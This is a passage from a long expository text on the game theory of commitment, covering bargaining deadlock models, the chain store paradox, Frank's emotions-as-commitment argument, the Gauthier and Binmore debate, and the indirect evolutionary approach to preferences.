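| 90%, ten rounds | 11 | 3 | 9 |

Bagwell's prediction did fairly well in the first round when the noise was noticeable, but it failed once players had some experience. Followers believed the report. When it said that the leader had committed, they gave way in all but 16 of 212 cases, and leaders learned to rely on this. (Huck and Müller attributed the lack of progress with perfect reports to boredom.) The numbers are small, and each player had only two options. Huck and Müller thought that with more options, play might settle somewhere between the two outcomes.

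Commitment can also fail when observing the leader is costly for the follower. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small observation cost eliminates the leader's advantage in many standard games. A follower who is sure what the leader did has no reason to check, and a leader who won't be checked has no reason to make a move that helps him only by influencing the follower. The advantage returns if players sometimes make mistakes. It also survives in one equilibrium of the model in Pelosse (2024), *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, where the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy.

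People may also fail to see the point of binding themselves. In *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007), pairs of students in Copenhagen demanded shares of 100 points, one after the other, and both got nothing if their demands came to more than 100. A second player who sees the first demand is in a weak position, since the first player can ask for 99. If she irrevocably refuses to look, and the first player knows it, the theory predicts an equal split. The 254 students played 15 rounds. When the first player could see whether the second had refused to look, second players learned to refuse, but slowly. When that choice was hidden, second players did best by looking, and they learned to do so much faster. Poulsen's explanation is that people start out believing that information is always good.

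### Two bonds that clash

A house buyer and a seller who have bound themselves to clashing prices can't make a deal. Vincent Crawford's 1982 model was an early attempt to explain why sensible people might end up in this position. Two bargainers announce demands at the same time, and if the demands clash, each then learns how much he would lose by backing down. Neither knows how much the other would lose, so both may stand firm, each hoping that the other has less to lose and will yield.

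Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen showed in 2008 that deadlock doesn't need this secrecy. It is enough that attempts to commit are cheap and sometimes fail. A simplified version shows the logic. Two people divide a sum of 1. Each can wait, or pay a small cost c to try to bind himself to taking everything, which succeeds with probability q. Someone who succeeds against an unbound opponent gets the whole sum (strictly, all but a crumb). If both are bound, neither gets anything, and if neither is bound, they split it equally. Against an opponent who tries, the two choices yield

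$$\text{try: } q(1-q) + \tfrac12(1-q)^2 - c, \qquad \text{wait: } \tfrac12(1-q).$$

Suppose two people are dividing a sum worth 1, and each can either wait or try to commit to demanding all of it. Trying costs c and succeeds with probability q. If one person succeeds, that person gets everything. If both succeed, they deadlock and get nothing, and if neither does, they split the sum equally. Against someone who tries, trying is better than waiting if c is less than q(1 − q)/2, and against someone who waits, the gain from trying is even larger. With q at 0.8 and c at 0.02, a person facing someone who tries expects 0.16 from trying and 0.10 from waiting, so both try. They deadlock 64% of the time, and each expects 0.16, compared with 0.5 if neither could commit. In the full model, bargainers can try to commit to any share, and both still try to commit to the whole sum.

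If a bond never failed (q = 1), trying to commit against someone certain to try would waste c, so one side may give way and leave the other with the whole sum. There is also an equilibrium in which both sides randomise and usually collide.

Deadlock can end if commitments lapse. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments last for a while and then lapse at random. Both sides open with incompatible demands and hold out until one side's commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the eventual terms. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), every commitment expires after a single round of offers, as when a delegation goes home for new instructions. The two sides then agree immediately, and the one who makes the first offer comes off worse. She gains nothing by committing herself, since she can wait to see what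 the other side has committed to and offer exactly that. The other side foresees this and commits to demanding the most she would concede.

Commitments on both sides can even help when each depends on the other, as with two donors who each pledge a million dollars if the other pays. In *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, Oechssler (2026) proved that binding pledges of this kind can lead players who meet repeatedly to an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

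Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested what happens when one or both sides can bind themselves before an ultimatum game. At a laboratory in Jena, 288 students played 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. Each pair divided 12 euros, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 and the responder nothing. In the ordinary game, the responder chose her lowest acceptable offer in secret. In a second version, the proposer saw that minimum before making an offer, and the responder couldn't go below it. In a third, both players bound themselves at the same time. If players care only about money, the theory predicts that the proposer takes all 12 euros in the ordinary game. In the other two versions, the responder should demand 10, and the proposer, who gains nothing by committing, should accept the remaining 2.

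Responders used the power to commit, but mostly to claim 6 euros. None claimed 10, although proposers in the ordinary game tried to keep 10 or more on 39 occasions. When both could commit, proposers also did so, and by the last rounds nearly everyone on both sides had settled on 5 or 6. By then responders earned about 6 euros in either commitment game, compared with roughly 3.6 in the ordinary one, while proposers' earnings were not significantly different. The predicted gap of 8 euros in the responder's favour never appeared. Averaged over all rounds, the two sides earned the same when only the responder could commit, and proposers earned slightly more when both could.

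The other surprise was how seldom they disagreed. All three versions should in theory always end in agreement, but only the two with commitment came close to 100% in the late rounds, and agreement was more than 20 percentage points less likely in the ordinary game. Part of the reason may be that a published minimum saves the proposer from guessing what the responder will accept. Chlaß and Miettinen favour another explanation, which also covers the modest demands. They suggest that people resent having their options cut off, and a commitment to more than half takes away the proposer's chance to offer an equal split. A general dislike of unequal shares wouldn't explain why responders claimed less than proposers did when their incentives were nearly mirror images.

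### When backing down has a price

A bond that one can break at a cost still has some force, as the house buyer's smaller forfeit did. Abhinay Muthoo's work in the 1990s made this into a general theory. Two people again divide a sum of 1 and first announce demands. Backing down costs person A an amount k_A for each unit she concedes, and person B an amount k_B, and both know these numbers. If the demands clash, they divide what is left after giving each the least he or she would accept rather than walk away. The only pair of demands from which neither gains by departing gives A a share of

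$$\frac{1+k_A}{2+k_A+k_B}.$$

If A loses 1 for each unit she retreats from her demand and B loses nothing by retreating, A gets two-thirds. Demanding more wouldn't help her. If she demanded 0.8, any share below 0.4 would be worth less to her than no deal, so they would divide the remaining 0.6 equally. She would get 0.7, lose 0.1 for having retreated from 0.8, and be left with 0.6. The person who would lose more by retreating gets more, as Schelling had argued, but the demands are compatible and nobody has to retreat. Crawford's bargainers, by contrast, can end in deadlock because neither knows how much the other would lose by retreating.

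People often choose commitments that are too weak to be credible. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which responders in an ultimatum game announced a minimum acceptable offer and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. A responder who names a minimum of 5 with a penalty of 2 would still gain 2 by accepting an offer of 4, compared with nothing for rejecting it, and the proposer can work that out. Proposers offered more when the minimum was fully credible, yet many responders chose weaker commitments.

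### The chain store

Reputation was Schelling's most general means of commitment, since carrying out a threat now makes the next one more believable. In 1978 Selten gave an example in which backward induction seems to prove that this can't work. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in one town after another a local rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival stays out, the chain gets 5 and the rival 1. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives both nothing.

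In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the rival, knowing this, enters. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't deter the twentieth rival, so the nineteenth enters too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters and the chain earns 40. But if the chain makes it known that it will fight in all but the last three towns, and the rivals believe this, it earns 5 in each of 17 towns and 2 in each of the other three, 91 in all. Even if ten of those 17 rivals entered to test the threat and the chain fought them, it would still earn 41. Selten accepted the logic of the induction but thought deterrence was a reasonable way for real people to behave.

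In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, solved this problem while keeping everyone rational. They dropped the assumption that the rivals are certain about the chain's motives. Suppose the rivals think there is a small probability p that the chain is "tough", meaning it would rather fight than share. An ordinary chain may now start a price war to be taken for a tough one.

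Selten's payoffs show how much this changes. In the last town an ordinary chain won't fight, so the rival compares a certain 1 from staying out with 2 or 0 from entering, and stays out only if p is above ½. In the town before, a price war costs an ordinary chain 2, but it may keep the last rival out, which is worth 3. When p is below ½, the ordinary chain fights some of the time, just often enough that anyone who has seen a price war thinks toughness and bluff equally likely. For this to be so, the overall chance of a price war must be 2p. The rival in that town therefore stays out if 2p is above ½, that is, if p is above ¼. Each extra town halves the figure again, so with n towns left a rival stays out if

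$$p > \frac{1}{2^{\,n}}.$$

If p is one in a thousand, the first 11 of the 20 rivals stay out, and an ordinary chain can expect to earn 73 instead of 40, with 55 coming from those 11 towns and 18 from the other nine. With 20 towns to go, a chance of one in a million is enough to keep the first rival out.

The result depends on which doubt the theorist chooses. Rivals have to suspect that the chain likes fighting, and a different suspicion would support different behaviour. Miettinen and Perea point out that bargaining models use the same device. If some people really do refuse to accept less than a certain share, flexible bargainers will copy them to win concessions, and agreement takes longer.

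### Bonds of temperament

A temper avoids some of these problems. No third party can release an angry man from his anger the way one could release the house buyer from his bet. Temper also doesn't depend on future dealings. In the chain store game, a bluff works because there are more towns to come. With one town left, a rival stays out only if he thinks the chain is more likely than not to be truly tough. A thief who robs a stranger in a place neither will visit again is in the same position as that last rival, so only a temper he believes is real will deter him.

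A temperament is harder to show to the other side than a contract. Halpern, Heller and Winter (2023) observe in *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* that the credibility of such commitments is often cultural and therefore imperfect. In their model, people commit themselves by treating some different payoffs as equally good. Someone who doesn't distinguish 10 from 11 has no reason to betray a partner in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 10 and betraying a cooperator pays 11. This can sustain cooperation if players are likely enough to notice when a partner starts to care about the difference. If they almost never notice, only the ordinary Nash equilibria remain.

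Obstinate people also meet one another, and then neither gets anything. Suppose people are randomly paired to divide 4 euros, and a share x of them visibly insist on 3 and never yield. The others accept the remaining 1 euro when their partner is obstinate and split equally among themselves. Obstinate people then average 3(1 − x) euros and flexible people 2 − x, so obstinate people earn more only while they make up less than half of the population. At one half, a quarter of all meetings are between two obstinate people, and everyone averages 1.5 euros, compared with 2 if all were flexible.

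A conscience can also be too strong or too weak. *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs* (Heller and Sturrock, 2017) models partners who promise each other effort on a joint project and feel bad if they break their word. In the model, evolution strongly favours people who find it moderately painful to break a promise.

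## Emotions and conscience as commitments

A painful conscience can make a promise credible without an elaborate bond, as a case in Schelling's 1960 book suggests. A kidnapper has lost his nerve and would like to free his victim, but he is afraid she will go to the police. She would gladly promise to keep quiet, but both know she will have no reason to keep her word once she is free. Schelling proposed that she confess to something disgraceful, or do something disgraceful in front of him, so that he could ruin her if she talked. She wouldn't have to do this if the kidnapper could see that breaking her word would torment her.

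In 1978 Schelling turned from acts of this sort to character traits. His two-page paper "Altruism, Meanness, and Other Potentially Strategic Behaviors" suggested that kindness and spite can benefit the people who have them, because others treat someone differently if they believe that person is kind or spiteful. He was also starting to apply his theory to self-control. Fontaine describes how Schelling, who sat on a National Academy of Sciences committee on substance abuse from 1976 to 1982, came to picture a person fighting a habit as two selves, each trying to restrict the other's choices as Cold War adversaries did.

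### Anger, gratitude and the last word

Gary Becker had already argued in 1974 that a loving parent can make a selfish child behave well. Suppose a selfish son can choose between an option that gives him 40 and his mother 70, and one that gives him 50 and her 30. If she shares nothing, he chooses the second. But if she loves him enough to split the family's money equally afterwards, he ends up with 55 from the first option and 40 from the second, so he chooses the first. His mother also ends up with 55 instead of 30, so her kindness benefits her too.

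Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1977 that the mother needs to move last. If she gives her son 15 before he chooses, he keeps it and takes the second course, which leaves him with 65 and her with 15.

Hirshleifer (1987), in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, extended the argument to anger and gratitude. He distinguished affections, such as love and hatred, which a person feels whatever the other does, from passions, which the other's actions provoke. The distinction matters in Schelling's game that requires both a threat and a promise. If Column goes left, the payoffs to Row and Column are 2, 5 when Row plays top and 1, 1 when Row plays bottom. If Column goes right, they are 4, 4 for top and 5, 0 for bottom.

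Suppose each unit that Column gets is worth half a unit to Row if she wishes him well, and minus half a unit if she wishes him ill.

| Row's feelings | Her reply to left | Her reply to right | Column chooses | Row, Column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Top | Bottom | Left | 2, 5 |
| Constant affection | Top | Top | Left | 2, 5 |
| Constant hatred | Bottom | Bottom | Left | 1, 1 |
| Anger at left, gratitude for right | Bottom | Top | Right | 4, 4 |

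Affection makes Row's promise to reward Column credible but leaves her unable to punish him, and hatred does the opposite. Only feelings that depend on what Column did make both her promise and her threat credible, and they earn her twice what she would get with no feelings. Any weight above a quarter is enough. As in the mother's case, Row has to move last, and Column has to know how she will feel.

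Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, tested whether anger makes threats more believable. People divided a dollar online in an ultimatum game. Before making an offer, each proposer received a written demand and a short video of the responder, an actress who looked either angry or neutral and demanded either half the money or 70% of it. When she demanded 70%, proposers offered more if she looked angry. When she demanded half, her expression made no difference, presumably because people already expect responders to turn down less than half. So anger seems to add credibility where a demand lacks it. But the actress was following a script, so proposers could not tell from her expression whether she would really reject an offer. The experiment shows that people believe angry faces, which can benefit people who fake anger as well as those who feel it.

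An earlier study by the same researchers found nearly the opposite for smiles. They filmed people talking before they played a prisoner's dilemma. Those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, but their partners weren't clearly more likely to cooperate with them.

Stating a threat may also strengthen the emotion behind it. *Credible Threats* (2025) proposes a theory in which spoken threats work through frustration and anger, and can have large effects where standard game theory predicts none. A responder who has announced that she will get 3 euros, and has come to expect that much, is likely to be angrier at an offer of 1 than if she had kept quiet. A proposer who understands this has a reason to take her announcement seriously.

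### Frank's honest and dishonest types

The economist Robert Frank made the fullest case for conscience as a commitment. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) starts with the example of blushing. Blushing when one lies is embarrassing, but people will trust a known blusher with opportunities they would keep from others. His 1988 book *Passions within Reason* applied the idea to a range of emotions. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, summarises two of them: guilt stops people from cheating when a cool calculation favours it, and anger makes them punish a cheat when the same calculation favours letting it go.

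Frank worked out the argument for honesty with a prisoner's dilemma in which two people can start a joint venture. If both cooperate, each gets 4, and if both defect, each gets 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the partner gets 0. Some people, the cooperators, have a conscience and always cooperate with a partner they have agreed to work with, while the rest, the defectors, always defect. The share of cooperators in the population is h.

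If nobody can tell the two types apart, people pair at random. A cooperator averages 4h, because only the other cooperators give her anything. A defector averages 6h + 2(1 − h), which equals 4h + 2. Defectors therefore average 2 more than cooperators whatever the value of h, so cooperators die out and everyone ends up earning 2.

Now suppose that anyone can tell cooperators from defectors at a glance. Cooperators work only with one another and get 4. Defectors can work only with other defectors and get 2, so now the defectors die out.

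Real cases fall in between, and Frank represented them by letting a cooperator inspect potential partners in exchange for 1 unit of her payoff. If she inspects, she can identify the other cooperators and work with one of them, which leaves her with 3 for certain. If she trusts whoever comes along, she gets 4h on average, where h is the share of cooperators in the population. Trusting blindly is better when h is more than three-quarters.

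| Share of cooperators | What cooperators do | Cooperators get | Defectors get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Inspect | 3 | 2 |
| 70% | Inspect | 3 | 2 |
| 80% | Trust anyone | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 90% | Trust anyone | 3.6 | 5.6 |

While cooperators make up less than 75% of the population, they check their partners, defectors can't find victims, and the cooperators' share rises. Above 75%, so few people would cheat them that they stop checking, and the defectors' share rises until checking is worthwhile again. The population therefore settles at three cooperators to every defector, where a cooperator does equally well by checking or not. If two in three cooperators check, a defector still finds enough victims to average 3, the same as a cooperator, so the shares stay stable.

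The mixture depends on the cost of inspection. If it is c, cooperators stop checking when their share passes

$$h^* = 1 - \frac{c}{4}.$$

In the model, 90% of the population cooperates when judging character costs 0.4, and 60% when it costs 1.6. Frank, in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, states the general rule that the more it costs to judge character, the more defectors a society will have. If the cost reaches 2, honesty has no advantage in the model, since a careful cooperator then gets no more than defectors get from one another.

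The 1987 paper also allows for signs of honesty that can mislead. Each person gives off a sign of some strength s, which is stronger on average in honest people but varies by chance, so a dishonest person will sometimes look more honest than an honest one. Write f_H(s) and f_D(s) for how common a sign of strength s is among the honest and the dishonest. The probability that someone showing it is honest is then

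$$\frac{h\,f_H(s)}{h\,f_H(s) + (1-h)\,f_D(s)}.$$

With Frank's payoffs, trusting a person is worth 4 times the probability that they are honest, while a venture in which both cheat is worth 2, so trusting is better only when that probability is above one half. Suppose an open manner is the only sign of honesty, and 80% of honest people have it but only 20% of dishonest people do. If half the population is honest, someone with an open manner has an 80% chance of being honest, and trusting them is worth 3.2. If only 20% of the population is honest, that chance falls to 50%, and trusting them is worth exactly 2.

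### How honesty gets started

That last figure shows a weakness. If fewer than one person in five is honest, an open manner is no longer worth trusting, and honest people gain nothing from having one. Any sign has the same problem. If one person in a thousand is honest, a sign has to be 999 times as common among the honest as among the dishonest to be right half the time.

If the strength of the sign follows a bell curve in each group, and the honest average is two standard deviations higher, a very strong sign will be reliable enough. But only about 7 in 1,000 honest people, or 7 in a million of the whole population, would show one that strong, and they would have to find one another.

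The model with inspection costs avoids the problem only because it assumes that a cooperator can find another cooperator at a total cost of 1, however rare they are. Suppose instead that each inspection costs 0.5 and she inspects strangers until she finds a cooperator. If cooperators make up a share h of the population, she inspects 1/h people on average and ends with an average payoff of 4 − 0.5/h. When h is below a quarter, this is less than the 2 that defectors get from each other, and trusting without inspecting would give her less than 1. Cooperators therefore die out if they start below a quarter of the population. Above a quarter, they spread until they reach about 85%, where inspection stops being worthwhile.

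Harrington (1989) published a critical comment on the model in the *American Economic Review*, and Frank (1989) replied. In his book, Frank accepted that a sign can't have evolved in order to signal, because its earliest traces would have meant nothing to anyone. It must have existed for some other reason, and observers later learned what went with it. Facial expressions could fit this account. Reed and DeScioli note that Charles Darwin thought they mainly served to prepare the face for what was coming. This would explain how people could have readable faces before anyone used them to judge honesty. The first few honest people would still have had to meet each other, which is easier in a small band, where two honest people among eight make up a quarter of the group.

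### Why a conscience and not just prudence

Frank argued that concern for reputation alone is a poor guard against temptation. The gain from cheating comes at once, while the damage to one's reputation comes later and may not come at all, and people give too much weight to what is immediate. Guilt helps because it is unpleasant at the moment of temptation. Someone who feels it will resist in many cases where someone concerned only with reputation would give in and eventually be caught. A long record of honest dealing is therefore evidence of a conscience, even though concern for reputation might have been enough to motivate each honest act.

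The same reasoning explains why Frank expected feelings to override calculation, even when the calculation is right. His book opens with a massacre of McCoys by Hatfields during a feud between the two Appalachian families. Matt Ridley's *Virtue is a grace*, in Prospect, explains the theory by distinguishing immediate self-interest from ultimate reward. The killers acted against their immediate interest, but a family expected to take revenge may suffer fewer attacks in the long run. The feud is an awkward example, since both families had that reputation and were attacked anyway.

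Frank's theory had less influence on research into cooperation than one might expect. Matthijs van Veelen, who works on the evolution of behaviour, writes in *The key to the evolution of morality was in Robert Frank's book* that he read the book, found it convincing and kept writing papers about prisoner's dilemmas. He now thinks the theory better fits games in which players move in turn, such as the trust game, because one player's known character can change the other's first move.

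### Deliberate and involuntary commitment

Schelling returned to the subject in 2001, in a volume on the evolution of commitment edited by the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse. His chapter, "Commitment: Deliberate versus Involuntary", distinguishes commitments people arrange from those they simply have. The house buyer placed his bet deliberately, to change the seller's expectations. A man with a violent temper didn't choose it and may wish he could get rid of it, but it changes other people's expectations just as well. Schelling's list of ways to become committed, which Fessler and Quintelier quote in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, includes filing a lawsuit, taking a public position and gathering speed before a crossing, and ends with "Emotionally, one becomes obsessed."

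A person who chooses a commitment can fit it to the occasion, make it no stronger than necessary and let it expire. An involuntary commitment, such as a hot temper, stays with a person in every situation. A hot-tempered man is safe from thieves but may also pick a fight with a policeman. However, nobody suspects him of staging his temper, whereas people facing a deliberate commitment will look for a hidden way out of it.

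Nesse's *Evolution and the Capacity for Commitment* makes a related distinction between commitments that resemble contracts and "subjective" ones that rest on emotions, such as a promise of lifelong love or a threat of murder. Fessler and Quintelier think this distinction is still too coarse, since Nesse counts concern for reputation as subjective. They call a commitment *subjective* if only the person's own feelings and values would make it painful to break, and *objective* if breaking it brings penalties from outside. In their example of a group of suicide bombers, one acts out of hatred, while another has already recorded a video announcing the attack, and his family would be shunned if he backed out. The first may falter at the last moment, but the second is more reliable whatever he now feels.

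They also object to Frank's description of emotions as commitment devices. In their usage, a device is something a person does to make a commitment hold, as when an alcoholic demoted for drinking pins the demotion letter to his drinks cabinet. Anger isn't an action of that kind. Calling it a device, they argue, divides the person into a strategist and a creature of feeling whose pains and pleasures influence what the strategist does. Schelling made such a division when he wrote about self-control. It is unnecessary for involuntary commitments, because natural selection or imitation can spread a temper that nobody planned if people who have it do better.

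### Is it rational to keep the commitment?

Suppose a trustee with no feelings either way has promised to return 4 of the 6 euros, has received the money, and will never meet the trustor again. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that she has a reason to pay. The game theorist Ken Binmore, above all in *Playing Fair* (1994), answered that Gauthier had tacitly assumed she could bind herself, though the game gives her no way to do so.

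Gauthier compared two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always does whatever has the highest payoff at the moment of choice. A *constrained maximiser* keeps agreements with people she expects to keep theirs, provided she gains from the arrangement, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning they can judge one another's dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

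Frank's payoffs give his condition a simple form. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other with probability p and get 4 each. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, she misjudges him with probability q and gets nothing while he gets 6. In all other cases each gets 2. The averages are

$$\text{constrained: } 2 + 2rp - 2(1-r)q, \qquad \text{straightforward: } 2 + 4rq.$$

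Constrained maximisers do better when

$$\frac{p}{q} > 1 + \frac{1}{r}.$$

If half the population is constrained, constrained people need to recognise each other more than three times as often as they are fooled. If only a tenth is constrained, they need to recognise each other more than eleven times as often as they are fooled, so Gauthier's argument has the same difficulty as Frank's when honest people are rare.

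Where the condition holds, a rational person choosing a disposition would choose to be constrained. Gauthier also argued, more controversially, that acting on that disposition is then rational. A theory of rational choice should help people's lives go well by their own lights. Its advice would be inconsistent if it recommended becoming someone who keeps promises but classed every kept promise as irrational. Gauthier thought the mistake was to judge each act by itself. The trustee who pays keeps 2 euros, while a straightforward maximiser whose disposition others can read gets nothing, so it is odd to insist that the maximiser is the rational one.

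Derek Parfit had already cast doubt on this step with an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out and leaves. Taking the drug was rational, but that hardly makes the man's ravings rational. Similarly, a person might benefit from becoming someone who keeps costly promises, even if keeping them is not rational.

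Gauthier later narrowed his claim, holding in "Assure and Threaten" (1994) that a person should carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never made it. Promises usually meet this condition. The trustee who pays has 2 euros, and without her promise she would have had nothing. A threat that fails to deter does not meet it, since the herdsman who goes after the thief is worse off than if he had never threatened anyone. On this view a rational person can make sincere promises but can't rationally carry out failed threats, so only feeling can explain vengeance.

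Binmore objects that the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma should already cover everything that matters to the players, including guilt. Defecting is then better whatever the other person does, so if someone prefers to cooperate, the game is not a prisoner's dilemma and the analyst has written down the wrong payoffs. If cheating a cooperator in Frank's game causes guilt worth more than 2, the payoff from cheating falls from 6 to less than the 4 from cooperating. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best response to a partner who cooperates. In a similar assessment of Frank, *Emotions as strategic signals* concludes that emotions can serve as commitment devices in assurance games, such as the stag hunt, but not in prisoner's dilemmas.

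Binmore made the same demand about dispositions. If people can fix their future conduct and show others that they have, both abilities belong in the game as moves, with their costs and chances of failure. Standard theory then predicts that people will use these abilities, as it does for Schelling's house buyer, and needs no new idea of rationality. If people lack them, the trustee with 6 euros in hand chooses between 6 and 2, and her earlier resolution gives her no reason to take the 2. Binmore thought that Gauthier had assumed these abilities without modelling them, by treating a disposition as something a person can choose and others can see. He called this the transparent disposition fallacy. He doubted that people can read each other well enough to justify the assumption, and explained cooperation among strangers mostly as habits learned in repeated dealings.

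Gauthier and Binmore disagree partly over what u, the measure of a person's preferences, should contain. Gauthier's constrained maximiser would like to keep the 6 euros but returns 4 anyway, so her conduct doesn't follow from her u alone. Binmore would say that if she returns 4, her u must rank that higher. Both would predict that she returns the 4 euros, so observing her conduct can't settle the point. Her fitness is w in either case, and it depends on whether the trustor could tell what she would do. Binmore's requirement that u match her conduct is the useful one for an evolutionary theory, because the theorist must then state who can see what and what they must give up to see it. Güth and Yaari's 1992 model does this by letting the preferences themselves evolve.

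## How the indirect evolutionary approach works

Unlike Gauthier's constrained maximiser, people in Güth and Yaari's model don't decide what kind of person to be. They act on preferences they have inherited or picked up from others, and preferences that lead to material success become more common. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, quote Güth and Yaari's proposal that economists should stop taking preferences as given and picture "an evolutionary process where preferences are determined as evolutionarily stable." Güth and the philosopher Hartmut Kliemt named the approach six years after that proposal.

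### The loop and the stability test

People meet in random pairs and play a game. Each does what is best by their own preferences, u, given what the other does, so the pair reaches a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are given by their preferences. The modeller then calculates each person's fitness, w, at that equilibrium. Types with higher average fitness become more common, and the next round starts with the new mix. Güth and Kliemt (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach*, describe this as a feedback in which preferences affect choices, choices affect evolutionary success, and success changes which preferences are common, even though nobody aims at evolutionary success.

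People adjust their behaviour within a lifetime, while the mix of types changes more slowly, over generations or as people imitate one another. By the time the mix has shifted noticeably, people have had time to settle into an equilibrium. Alger and Weibull add that people need not be in equilibrium at all times, because the analysis only concerns whether newcomers would do better than everyone else if the population did reach one.

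The test for stability has the same form as the one for strategies. Suppose nearly everyone has preferences u and a small share ε has preferences v. Write W(u, v) for the fitness that someone with preferences u earns in equilibrium against someone with preferences v. Then u is stable against v if, for every small enough ε,

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,W(u,u) + \varepsilon\,W(u,v) > (1-\varepsilon)\,W(v,u) + \varepsilon\,W(v,v).$$

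As before, a very rare newcomer's success depends first on how W(v, u) compares with W(u, u).

The important difference from the earlier test is in W(v, u). A resident whose type is a strategy, such as fishing at 4, follows it whoever the newcomer is, but a resident whose type is a preference responds to the newcomer's preferences. A newcomer can therefore gain by having preferences that draw a more favourable response, which is Schelling's advantage from commitment. This requires residents to see the newcomer's preferences, and the examples below assume that they can.

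### Responders who refuse and trustees who feel guilty

Güth and Yaari used the ultimatum game as their example, comparing people who care only about money with people inclined to reject unfair offers. Noeske (2011), in *A Dynamic Model of Reciprocity with Asymmetric Equilibrium Payoffs*, points out that the second type has a limited sense of fairness, since they get no satisfaction from making fair offers themselves.

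The 4-euro version shows how the model works. Suppose some people reject anything below 2, the rest accept 1 but not 0, and everyone is equally likely to propose or respond. Both types propose in the same way, offering 2 to a partner who would reject less and 1 to a partner who wouldn't. A person's average earnings are then:

| | Partner insists on 2 | Partner accepts 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Insists on 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
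| Accepts 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

A person who insists on 2 earns half a euro more than one who accepts 1, whoever the partner is, so the insistent type spreads from any starting share until nobody else is left. Everyone then averages 2 euros, the same as when everyone accepted 1, so the insistent type gained only at the others' expense. No one rejects an offer at any point, because proposers can see their partner's type.

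In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, Güth (1995) reached a similar result for people who retaliate when it is too late to prevent the harm. In *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, Huck and Oechssler (1998) found that a taste for punishing unfair offers can survive in small groups even when proposers can't see it.

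Other theorists have tried to explain rejections without assuming that commitment benefits the responder. A responder who turns down 1 euro out of 10 loses 1 euro, while the proposer loses 9, so selection removes responders' mistakes more slowly and proposers have reason to offer extra to avoid rejection. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, compared models of this kind with laboratory results. If refusing never benefits the responder, the most common minimum acceptable offer should be zero, and higher minimums should be steadily rarer. The experiments don't show that pattern. This leaves explanations in which refusing does benefit the responder, which it can do by making her known as someone who refuses.

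Güth and Kliemt applied the approach to trust. Brennan, Güth and Kliemt (1997), in *Trust in the Shadow of the Courts*, give the game in full. The trustor can decline to trust, which gives both players s. If the trustor trusts, the trustee can reward this, which gives both r, or exploit it, which gives the trustee 1 and the trustor nothing. The payoffs satisfy 0 < s < r < 1. A trustee with a conscience also suffers a cost m from exploiting, which counts in u but not in w. Exploiting is therefore worth 1 − m to this trustee and rewarding is worth r, so the trustee rewards trust if

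$$m > 1 - r.$$

With r at 0.7 and s at 0.4, a conscience that makes exploitation feel 0.3 worse is just enough to remove the temptation. Trustors who can see whether a trustee has a conscience trust only those who do, so conscientious trustees earn 0.7 and the others 0.4. Both types earn the same as trustors, because their own conscience doesn't affect whom they trust. Conscience therefore spreads from any starting share of the population, whereas Frank's honest types needed a critical mass when they had to pay for each inspection.

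Each person earns 0.4 in a population without a conscience and 0.7 in a population with one. Nobody in the second population feels guilt, because nobody exploits anyone. As Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt point out in *From Teleology to Evolution*, the conscience matters only if it is strong enough to change behaviour, and any value of m above 0.3 works equally well. The model therefore predicts a minimum strength of conscience but not an exact one. If trustors can't see who has a conscience, exploiters earn 1 whenever they are trusted, and conscience becomes less common.

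A modeller has to decide how much to leave to evolution and how much to reasoning. Berninghaus and colleagues compared four versions of a trust game in which trustors could pay for an imperfect report on the trustee. In the first, players deliberately choose whether to have a conscience. In the second, conscience evolves and people reason about everything else. In the third, the habit of buying reports evolves too, and in the fourth, players don't reason at all. All four versions gave similar results, so their predictions can't show which is right. Berninghaus and colleagues think the choice should depend on what actually shapes people's behaviour.

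### Altruism and spite

A conscience of this kind either works or doesn't. Caring about another person comes in degrees, so a model of it can say how much people should care. Helmut Bester and Güth built such a model in 1998, using games like the shared lake and the rowing boat. Fitness is

$$w(x,y) = (10 + ky)\,x - x^2,$$

where k is −½ in the lake and +½ in the boat. A person puts a weight α on the partner's fitness and so tries to maximise

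$$u(x,y) = w(x,y) + \alpha\,w(y,x).$$

An altruist has a positive α, a spiteful person has a negative one, and a fitness-maximiser has α = 0. Bester and Güth considered only weights from 0 to 1. In 2000 Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov separately extended the model to include spite by allowing negative weights.

Setting the derivative of u with respect to x to zero gives the best response

$$x = 5 + \frac{k(1+\alpha)}{2}\,y.$$

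The weight changes only the slope, which is how strongly a person reacts to the partner's effort. In the lake, two fitness-maximisers each choose an effort of 4 and get a fitness of 16.

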